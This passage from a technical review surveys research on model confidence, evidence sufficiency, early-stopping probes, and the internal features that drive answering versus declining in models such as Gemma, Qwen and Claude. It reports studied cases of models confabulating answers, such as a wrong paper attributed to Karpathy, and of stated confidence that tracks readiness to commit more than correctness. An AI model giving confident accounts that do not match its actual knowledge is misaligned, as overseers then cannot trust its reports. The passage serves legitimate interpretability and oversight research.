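A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still ignore the evidence. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time from one state of a problem and 100% from another. A confidence of 0.6 in both states is well calibrated because it matches the average, but its mean squared error is (0.4² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.16. Li and colleagues prove that this error always splits into two parts, one from getting a problem's average success wrong and one from failing to follow changes between its states. In this example, all of the error comes from the second part. They therefore also report a change correlation, which compares changes in confidence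 with changes in success as evidence is added to the same problem.

The experiments used three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and Kimi K2.6, which is from a different model family. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, and MedQA contains diagnostic cases derived from the US medical licensing examination. The table gives the range across the four models, with AUROC measuring how well correct answers are distinguished from wrong ones.

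| Dataset | AUROC before training | AUROC after | Change correlation before | Change correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.69–0.79 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.39–0.47 |
| MedQA | 0.71–0.76 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.37–0.45 | 0.47–0.63 |
| MuSiQue | 0.74–0.78 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.27–0.43 | 0.61–0.72 |

The Brier score against the measured success rates fell by 20 to 60%. Part of the improvement came from learning which problems are hard. Training the 9-billion-parameter Qwen only on complete evidence raised its AUROC on MuSiQue from 0.75 to 0.79, and training on all the evidence states raised it to 0.83.

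Training also made the model's confidence a better measure of whether evidence was useful or merely relevant. In some MuSiQue questions, each paragraph supplies a fact needed to look up the next. Given only the first two of three paragraphs, the untrained model had an average confidence of 0.71 but answered correctly only 6% of the time. After training, average confidence with the same evidence was 0.16.

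The ranking transferred better than the level, as it did for the directions and probes in reading tasks. After training on MIMIC, the 9-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.78 on MedQA, compared with 0.75 before any training and 0.82 after training on MedQA itself. Training on MedQA also improved its ranking on MIMIC, but its Brier score there was worse than the untrained model's (0.167 against 0.124). A different model from the one that answers can also make the estimate. The largest Qwen, trained on Kimi's success rates, predicted them about as well as Kimi did.

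### The same evidence for two models

An example from Joren and colleagues shows how the same evidence can be enough for one model but not another. The question is which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. Suppose model A learned in training that Christina Applegate played Kelly Bundy, and model B did not. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

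| Documents supplied | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate | Joren and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film's actresses | 0.9 | 0.2 | insufficient |
| The film's actresses and their roles in the series | 0.9 | 0.9 | sufficient |

If a system answers only when the success rate is at least 0.7, model A should answer from the first set of documents and model B should search for more. Joren and colleagues' label is the same for both models. It is still useful for model A, because A's answer is probably right but a reader cannot check it against the first set of documents.

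Real models differ in this way too. On the same 302 MedQA test states, Li and colleagues found average success rates of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.62 for the three Qwen models, in order of size, and 0.71 for Kimi. The lowest and highest averages differ by 0.27, so those two models' success rates must differ by at least that much on at least one state.

A success rate can also be low when no evidence is missing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen was given only the history of a two-day-old boy who was vomiting bile and had not passed his first stool. It correctly diagnosed Hirschsprung's disease in two of ten answers, and in all ten when an X-ray and a biopsy result were added. The model was also right in two of ten answers to a convoluted MuSiQue question that asks, in effect, when the Republicans took control of the Senate, but there it already had all three supporting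 paragraphs.

Both states have an estimated success rate of 0.2, but they call for different responses. In the medical case, an overseer should get the biopsy. For the MuSiQue question, more documents may not help, and the overseer should check the answer or use a better model. SuffiCE's option to "seek more information" therefore suits only the medical case. But SuffiCE's confidence was 0.50 in the medical case and 0.19 for the MuSiQue question, so it favoured a search more strongly where the evidence was already complete.

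The sceptic's argument is weak mainly because it defines sufficiency as expected correctness, which makes the two identical by definition. That definition is legitimate, and it works well for deciding whether to trust an answer. But it removes a distinction that an overseer needs when deciding what to do about a low score.

### Predicting success from the question alone

When a question comes without documents, a model can rely only on what it learned in training. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states at the end of such a question predict whether its answer will be right. For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the mean hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it answered incorrectly. The questions used to compute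 this difference came from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection.

They label each question by whether the model's single answer is correct. They set the models to always pick the most probable next word, so repeating a question gives the same answer. The success rate p\*(x) is then either 0 or 1, and model-relative sufficiency and correctness give the same label.

The table shows AUROC across the six models. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on a separate model's numerical summary of each question's text, and also asked the six models to state their confidence. Both the direction and the text classifiers learned from TriviaQA alone.

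| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

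On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so predicting success there does not require access to hidden states. On new kinds of question, excluding GSM8K, the direction scored best in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the medal questions for one Qwen model, where the text classifier was slightly better, and arithmetic for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the model's stated confidence scored best, at 0.91.

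The direction may mainly track how familiar a subject is. In one model, the highest-scoring correct birth years were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Some near misses also scored high, such as 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. Familiarity is plausibly part of having enough to answer, but it cannot show whether the fact the model retrieves is right.

Some models replied "I don't know" to questions even though the prompt told them to answer. These questions lay further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction therefore also captures confidence. The method may explain part of this pattern, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction. They did not steer the models, so the experiment does not show that being near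 the "wrong" end causes a model to decline to answer.

The trivia direction was close to chance at predicting success on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. It did well on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so it fails on problems with several steps rather than on numbers in general. Directions trained on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well, so the hidden states do contain information about success on these problems that the trivia direction does not capture.

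*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also makes its prediction before the model writes anything, using a score called Internal Confidence that requires no training. It counts a model as having sufficient knowledge for a question if the model answers correctly when always picking the most probable next word, and as lacking it otherwise. The label is again correctness, although the paper describes it as knowledge. Under this definition, a model can never have enough and be wrong, or lack enough and be right, so two of the four cases in the example about Ali's country disappear. The paper calls the definition a heuristic, not an absolute measure of knowledge.

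### Accurate on familiar questions, consistent elsewhere

A model trained to predict its own success might learn to predict something else. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined this in ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. The training label was accuracy, meaning the probability a model gives to the correct option. This is the same quantity as p\*(x), computed exactly instead of estimated from samples.

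Each model learned to predict its accuracy before answering, using added weights and a linear readout. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions. The correlation with accuracy was only 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the readout afterwards. Some of the improvement may come from replacing words with a numerical readout.

The researchers then compared the predictions with output consistency,

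C = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks evenly among them. It takes no account of which option is correct. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

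On medical questions, the predictions of one 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training ones, while the medical and science tests covered new subjects. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

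Yax and colleagues explain this as two ways of predicting success. A model can learn how well it does on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could from its results. Such predictions are accurate but limited to similar questions. A model can also use how consistently it gives the same answer. That measure is available for any question but cannot reveal a mistake the model makes consistently. When the researchers placed the readout halfway through the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. Information about consistency therefore seems to be present in the middle of the network, and the readout does not depend on copying it from the final output.

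The result weakens the case for treating a trained success forecast as a sufficiency signal. On unfamiliar questions, the forecast may show only that the model answers consistently, and a model that learned a false fact in training can answer as consistently as one that learned the truth. Li and colleagues' transfer tests compare SuffiCE's confidence with success but not with consistency, so they do not show whether it also shifts to tracking consistency. Yax and colleagues' models are small. Larger ones may have learned fewer false facts, which would make consistency a better guide to accuracy, though the two would still differ.

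### When a reasoning model has thought enough

Reasoning models write out long working before they give a final answer. In mathematics and logic problems, the question usually contains all the evidence, so the model adds only working as it goes. If that working counts as part of what the model has to answer from, the model has enough once an answer given at that point would probably be right. Having enough to answer is then nearly the same as being right, and the practical question is when the model should stop reasoning.

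Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split the reasoning into pieces that each contained an intermediate answer, and used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. They then trained a small probe to predict this correctness label from the hidden state at the end of each piece.

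For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on logic questions. Probes trained on one school mathematics dataset worked well on another, but their probabilities were badly calibrated on harder competition problems. A probe could also predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% after a tenth of the piece and about 74% after 95%, compared with a peak of 79%. AUROC is better evidence than accuracy here, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be almost as accurate as the probe at its peak.

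Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model early on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. The model stopped once the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability above 0.85 of being right. This cut the text it generated by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, the model generated 19% less text and accuracy did not change. For the same amount of text, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.8.

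The researchers conclude that the models encode correctness but don't make full use of it. The saving shows that much of the later working was unnecessary, but not that the probe recognised correct answers. Most intermediate answers on easy problems are right, so a probe that detected only whether a problem was easy could also save text by stopping early.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests that explanation directly. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The one in this study, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and uses four loops. The model worked on synthetic logic puzzles, and a probe predicted whether its final answer would be correct. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the working, before the model had stated any answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the words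 the model had written.

Most of that advantage disappeared when the baseline included puzzle difficulty. On 1,164 new puzzles, a baseline that combined the word probabilities with facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the proof it needed, had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states had 0.683. Combining them all gave 0.734, but the gain of 0.053 over the baseline could still be zero.

The study also paired right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. In most pairs, the wrong attempt reached its answer sooner, and the probe's success came almost entirely from those pairs. It scored the right attempt higher in 76% of them and in 52% of the rest. This is consistent with the model giving wrong answers because it answers before it has thought enough. In this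 setting, a probe trained on correctness labels may therefore learn something closer to sufficiency.

The finding is narrow. A simple classifier that used only the words of the puzzle and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe on pairs, so the visible text contains much of the same information. On GSM8K, the probe picked the right attempt in 53% of pairs, and on another version of the model in 57%, neither of which was clearly better than chance.

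A third approach uses no probe or training labels and instead asks the model itself. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to score the sufficiency of its working from 0 to 100 whenever it writes a word such as "wait". If the score is 100, the model stops and answers. The model scores sufficiency, but the researchers define the ideal stopping point as the earliest one from which the model can already answer correctly, so their standard is again correctness.

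The method shortened the output of three Qwen3 models on five mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Reduction in length | Accuracy without early stopping | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

Answer-confidence was a worse stopping rule. When Xiang and colleagues had a model give a trial answer and stop if the answer's probability was high, the model often stopped too soon because it also gave high probabilities to wrong answers. Yax and colleagues found the same weakness in consistency.

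How the model was asked for a score also mattered. The method puts the question and the working into a separate prompt, as if the model were assessing someone else's work. When the researchers instead asked for a score in the middle of the reasoning, the model generated 45% more text on a set of 500 problems, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.2%, a difference of only about four problems. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the scores, so neither result shows how often working that scored 100 was really sufficient.

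A stopping rule may not need to estimate sufficiency or correctness. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) tested ways to run a smaller Ouro model for fewer than four loops. A trained probe for stability saved more computation than the model's built-in stopping mechanism, but it showed no clear advantage over an untrained measure of how much the model's predictions changed from one loop to the next. On one benchmark unlike its training data, the probe also lowered accuracy by 3.26 percentage points, exceeding the 1-point limit the researchers had set. The untrained measure detects only that the predictions have stopped changing, which can happen when they are wrong.

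## What makes a model answer rather than hold back

With the probes and stopping rules described so far, an outside system controls whether the model answers. Many models also decline some questions without any probe or gate. Researchers have traced the choice between answering and declining to recognition of the name in the question and to a threshold on the model's confidence in its answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

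Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder*, such as the one Wagner used for the questions about countries, finds directions without labels. Researchers train it to rebuild each of a model's hidden states from a few items in a long list of directions. For a hidden state x, it computes

a(x) = f(xW_enc + b_enc), and then x ≈ a(x)W_dec + b_dec.

The vector a(x) has many more entries than x, and f sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for each nonzero entry, so only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry is a *feature*, and the matching row of W_dec is its direction. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it, and they can steer the model with the feature's direction.

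### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to names a model knows. They tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

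For each feature they computed a separation score,

s = f_known − f_unknown,

where f is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on every known name and no unknown one scores 1. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, and did the same for unknown names with the sign reversed. In the smaller Gemma, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

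Because the labels come from the model's own answers, these features track something close to model-relative sufficiency, but for the subject of a question rather than the question itself. A model that gets two facts about a player right counts as knowing that player, even if it cannot supply a third.

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name, and also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example the model then invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Refusals fell much further when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction. The autoencoders were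 trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

The steering was strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the hidden states, and its effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering may also have disrupted the model's recall of facts. Some attention heads copy facts about a subject from the end of its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to names the model knows. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to well-known names. When a steered model declines a question about a famous player, the steering may therefore have prevented it from retrieving the fact, as well as falsely signaling that it lacked the information.

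The features had less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular person or title, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name feature changed these answers only slightly.

### A default "can't answer" response

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduces a method for showing how features affect one another. The method replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to imitate those layers using features that are easier to interpret. Researchers can then graph the features that contributed to a reply. In a companion study, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

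When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The graph for this reply contained a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant corrects a premise or reports that it lacks information. Features that are active for any question to the assistant feed into this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency.

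A question about Michael Jordan's sport overrides this default. Features specific to Jordan activate features for known names and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this by switching on the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they switched the same features off for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes used words that suggest uncertainty.

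Unexpectedly, switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, whereas adding the unknown-name direction was enough to make Gemma decline a question about a famous player. The interventions on Claude also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit can let an invented answer through. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The steps appear to be as follows:

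1. Karpathy's name activates several of the known-name and known-answer features, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's name does.
2. These features inhibit the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features, so the default refusal does not take effect.
3. The model now has to produce a title, but it does not recall one of Karpathy's papers.
4. It names a famous paper from Karpathy's field, which is a plausible guess.

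When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features on this question, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough inhibition the model declined to answer. The same request about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, activated none of the known-answer features they had identified, and the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

The known-name and known-answer features signal that the model has enough to answer. With Karpathy, this signal is a false positive, because the model recognises his name but the question requires a particular fact about him. An overseer who relied on these features might not look for the further evidence this question needs.

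This is a single example, and the researchers chose their case studies from cases where the method worked. They infer the third step from the wrong answer and did not directly measure what the model could recall. They also leave open whether the circuit reflects knowledge of the model's own memory or just a reasonable guess about which names it is likely to know.

### A small model that answers by default

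Some models have the opposite default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure ones, and 488 about events after the model's training data ended. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong but declined none of them, which suggests that unfamiliar subjects don't trigger its refusals. All 147 refusals were on questions about the recent events. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, so the date seems to trigger refusal in this model.

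Kazei then searched the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder for any that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. One feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. It mainly makes the reply start with "As", the first word of the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". No comparable feature marked the wrong answers. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default. The search could have missed something, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

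Another model in the experiment, Llama 3.2 3B, declined 97.5% of the recent-events questions it failed to answer correctly, which is closer to Claude's default. Kazei attributes the difference to the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. That is plausible, but a comparison of a few small models can't establish it.

Kazei also steered Qwen along the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The table gives results for 30 questions in each group. "Towards refusal" means adding a vector about 0.9 times the length of the average hidden state, and "away from refusal" means subtracting one about 1.2 times that length.

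| Original reply | Towards refusal | Away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% began like a refusal, 30% were refusals | 0% began like a refusal, 10% were refusals |
| Refusal | 100% were refusals | 17% were refusals, 77% were wrong answers |
| Right answer | 57% were still right | 93% were still right |

Most of the replies that began like refusals still went on to give an answer. Kazei then forced the model to begin with the usual refusal words, without changing the hidden states. About a third of the replies became refusals, roughly the same share as with steering. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens, while the rest depends on the words already written and on whether the model knows the fact. Steering the model away from refusal mostly produced wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

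This weakens the case for treating a refusal direction as a sufficiency signal. Lavi and colleagues chose their direction for its effect on the first token of "unanswerable", so it may also act mainly on the start of the reply. The refusal rate also depends on the strength of the push. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals with a push many times the length of the hidden state, but only 30 to 40% with pushes shorter than the hidden state. Equally short pushes in random directions turned 3 to 20% into refusals. The strength of the push may therefore partly explain why Ferrando and colleagues got near-total refusal in a model of the same size.

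### A threshold on confidence

A model that recognises a name may still be unsure of the answer, so recognition alone does not determine whether it responds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, tests whether models in this position compare their confidence with a threshold to decide whether to answer. The study used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, which are mostly much larger than the models discussed so far but older than the frontier models of late 2026. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, and gave each four possible answers.

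In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer and rescaled it to match accuracy more closely, using a constant fitted on another 1,000 questions. They also asked each model to state its confidence.

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and that it was better to be safe. In fact, every question had one. The researchers then predicted abstention from first-phase confidence with the formula

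P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, C is the rescaled confidence and D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is as likely to abstain as to answer.

| Model | Right answers in phase 1 | Abstentions in phase 2 | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
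| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. The chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose, by about 12 percentage points for a 0.1 rise. Confidence still left much of the behaviour unexplained, scoring 0.106 alone on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. No other predictor scored above 0.02.

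The figure of 77% is also uncertain. The published coefficients for a version of the formula that uses only confidence are 2.746 and −4.871, which put the halfway point at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding difficulty barely changed the fit, so it is hard to see why it would move the halfway point by 21 points. Confidence and abstention are related whichever figure is right.

Being able to abstain made GPT-4o only slightly more reliable. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 30 correctly and 13 wrongly, and declined 57. If it also got those 30 right when it had to answer every question, then it had correctly answered about 34 of the 57 it later declined.

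### Steering confidence and changing the threshold

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, the one model whose hidden states they could alter. They ranked examples by the margin

m = (highest probability among the four answers) − (probability of abstaining),

using only questions that the model had chosen to answer and got right. The steering vector is the difference between the average hidden states of 25 high-margin examples and 25 low-margin ones. They added it at up to 6% of the typical length of a hidden state, a far gentler push than the ones that Ferrando and colleagues or Kazei used.

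On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Without steering, it abstained about 28% of the time. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. Out of every 100 questions, the model went from about 20 right answers and 14 wrong ones to about 50 right and 43 wrong. About half of the extra answers were right, so steering made the model more willing to answer without making it much more selective.

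The steering could work by shifting the model's confidence, which moves probability from abstaining to answering, or by changing its policy, meaning how likely it is to abstain at a given level of confidence. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each route. The shift in confidence accounted for an estimated 67.1% of the effect and the change in policy for 26.2%. When they controlled for difficulty, the share for confidence was 71.0%.

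This split is weaker evidence than it seems because the measure of confidence is almost the same thing as the outcome. It is defined as

M = (change in the highest answer probability) − (change in the probability of abstaining).

Gemma picks the option with the highest probability, so it abstains when abstaining is more probable than any answer. M is the change in the gap between the most probable answer and abstaining. Almost anything that makes the model answer more often will therefore raise M, whether it increases confidence in the answer or only makes the model less inclined to abstain.

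In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model in the prompt to judge its confidence silently, answer if it was above a threshold T, and otherwise choose the fifth option, which was to seek advice. They varied T from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. All four models abstained more often as T rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions a model would decline. In GPT-4o, the threshold and confidence had effects of about the same size.

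The models followed the instruction loosely. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold, T, passes 80. GPT-4o already abstained half the time at T = 46, Gemma at 54, Qwen at 67 and DeepSeek at 76. Gemma largely ignored the original prompt, so the researchers used another model to write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that worked best. An overseer could use such an instruction to make a model more or less cautious, but would need to measure the stated percentage's effect before relying on it.

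### Confidence or readiness to commit

The experiments show that something inside the models affects whether they answer. It may be an estimate of being right, but it could also be *readiness to commit*, a tendency to choose an answer that depends only partly on how likely the answer is to be correct. The steering vector could reflect this tendency because the researchers built it from the margin between answering and abstaining. All 50 examples they used to build it were right answers, so it cannot be a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones.

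The examples differ mainly in confidence. The average probability of the chosen answer was 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group, a gap of 0.35. The probability of abstaining differed by only 0.15, at 0.12 and 0.27. But in the low group the chosen answer and abstaining were almost tied, so these were also the cases where the model was closest to abstaining. A more decisive test would apply the vector when there is no option to abstain. The model's probabilities should become more concentrated on one answer if the vector carries confidence, but should hardly change if it carries only reluctance to abstain.

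*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also provides evidence against the commitment reading. Confidence measured in the first phase, when the models could not abstain, predicts later abstention, so it cannot simply reflect a decision to hold back. The researchers also trained probes to predict Gemma's confidence from its hidden states. Just before the answer, the probes accounted for 58% of the variation in the rescaled probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. At the end of the question, before the model had processed the options, they predicted neither. The signal therefore depends on comparing the options, which is evidence against a habit of holding back on certain topics.

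These findings are correlational, however. The causal evidence comes from a vector built when the model could abstain, and the researchers did not manipulate the measure that is free of any decision to abstain.

The results for stated confidence make the commitment reading more plausible. Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the rescaled probability, difficulty and wording. Yet it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the rescaled probability. In Gemma, stated confidence predicted abstention better than the rescaled probability did, although its AUROC for correctness was only 0.53, close to guessing. A measure that barely tracks correctness can therefore still predict well whether a model will answer. The follow-up *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks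 Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), which also uses a two-stage abstention test, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

A correctness signal does not seem to drive abstention independently of confidence. The researchers trained a probe to predict from Gemma's hidden states whether its answer was right, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The part of the probe's score that the two confidence measures could not explain predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). Kazei's steering experiment also suggests that correctness has no separate role. Steering either way along a direction for correctness had similar effects, and it did not give the model answers it lacked.

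The experiment provides less evidence about sufficiency. Every question had a right answer among its options, so answerability never varied, and the models received no evidence whose completeness could vary. Only model-relative sufficiency varied, and on these questions it is hard to distinguish from confidence. The results therefore do not show whether a model that was confident in a guess would still hold back for lack of evidence.

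Just before Gemma answered in the first phase, its hidden states predicted abstention in the second phase with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers had removed what both confidence measures could explain. Further controls for difficulty, wording and the spread of probability over the four answers lowered this only to about 0.75. At the end of the question, before the options, the AUROC was about 0.6, so most of the signal arises as the model reads the options. The researchers leave open what the signal represents. It could reflect how familiar the names in the options are, which would link the confidence threshold to the name features in Gemma and Claude. It could also be a readiness to commit to an answer that is present even before the model is allowed to abstain.

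## How stated confidence is computed and why it departs from accuracy

In the abstention experiments, models' stated confidence helped predict whether they would answer but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. To explain this gap, researchers have traced how a model arrives at the confidence it states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) starts from two kinds of theory about confidence in people and animals.

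In a *first-order account*, one signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence. In a language model, that signal would be the probability of the answer's words, so stated confidence would reflect only answer-confidence. In a *second-order account*, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the finished answer, which can use partly different information. Similarly, a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

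Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives 40% probability to Sydney, 35% to Canberra and the rest to other cities, so it answers "Sydney". A first-order system could report 40% confidence, but it could not then rank Canberra higher, because its only ranking is the one that produced the answer. A second-order system could evaluate "Sydney" against the question and judge another city more likely. A confidence of 40% already implies that the answer is probably wrong, so Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) go too far in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* when they argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors at all.

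### Where Gemma holds its confidence

A model might compute its confidence only on request, or it might evaluate each answer automatically and keep the result. Kumaran and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which answered 77% of 7,858 trivia questions correctly. They then gave it a new prompt containing the question, its earlier answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer with one of ten verbal labels. The model processes text from left to right, so any confidence represented in its hidden state at the line break must come from the question and answer, not from the request that follows.

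The researchers built a steering direction from 25 answers that the model rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance". As in the abstention experiments, all 50 answers were right, so the direction reflects ratings rather than correctness. Stated confidence rose when they added the direction at the line break and fell when they subtracted it. This effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating, had its strongest effect later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

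The researchers then used *activation patching*, which involves disrupting a model's processing and then restoring one hidden state to see how much of the original behaviour returns. When they replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, stated confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original state at the line break, only at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. The recovery was partial, but the disruption was still affecting every other position.

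To test whether the state at the line break encodes only the answer's content, the researchers also moved these states between questions. Replacing the state from a highly rated answer with one from a low-rated answer lowered the model's stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings did not produce these shifts. The transplanted state therefore carries something that raises or lowers the rating for an unrelated question. This could be an evaluation of the answer, but a general signal that the subject is familiar would have the same effect.

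Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens, which cuts the direct flow of information between them. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, they found the following effects:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the last prompt token to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control |
| From the last prompt token to the line break | about 21%, mainly at layers 30 to 36 |
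| From the line break to the answer | about 20%, mainly at layers 22 to 28 |

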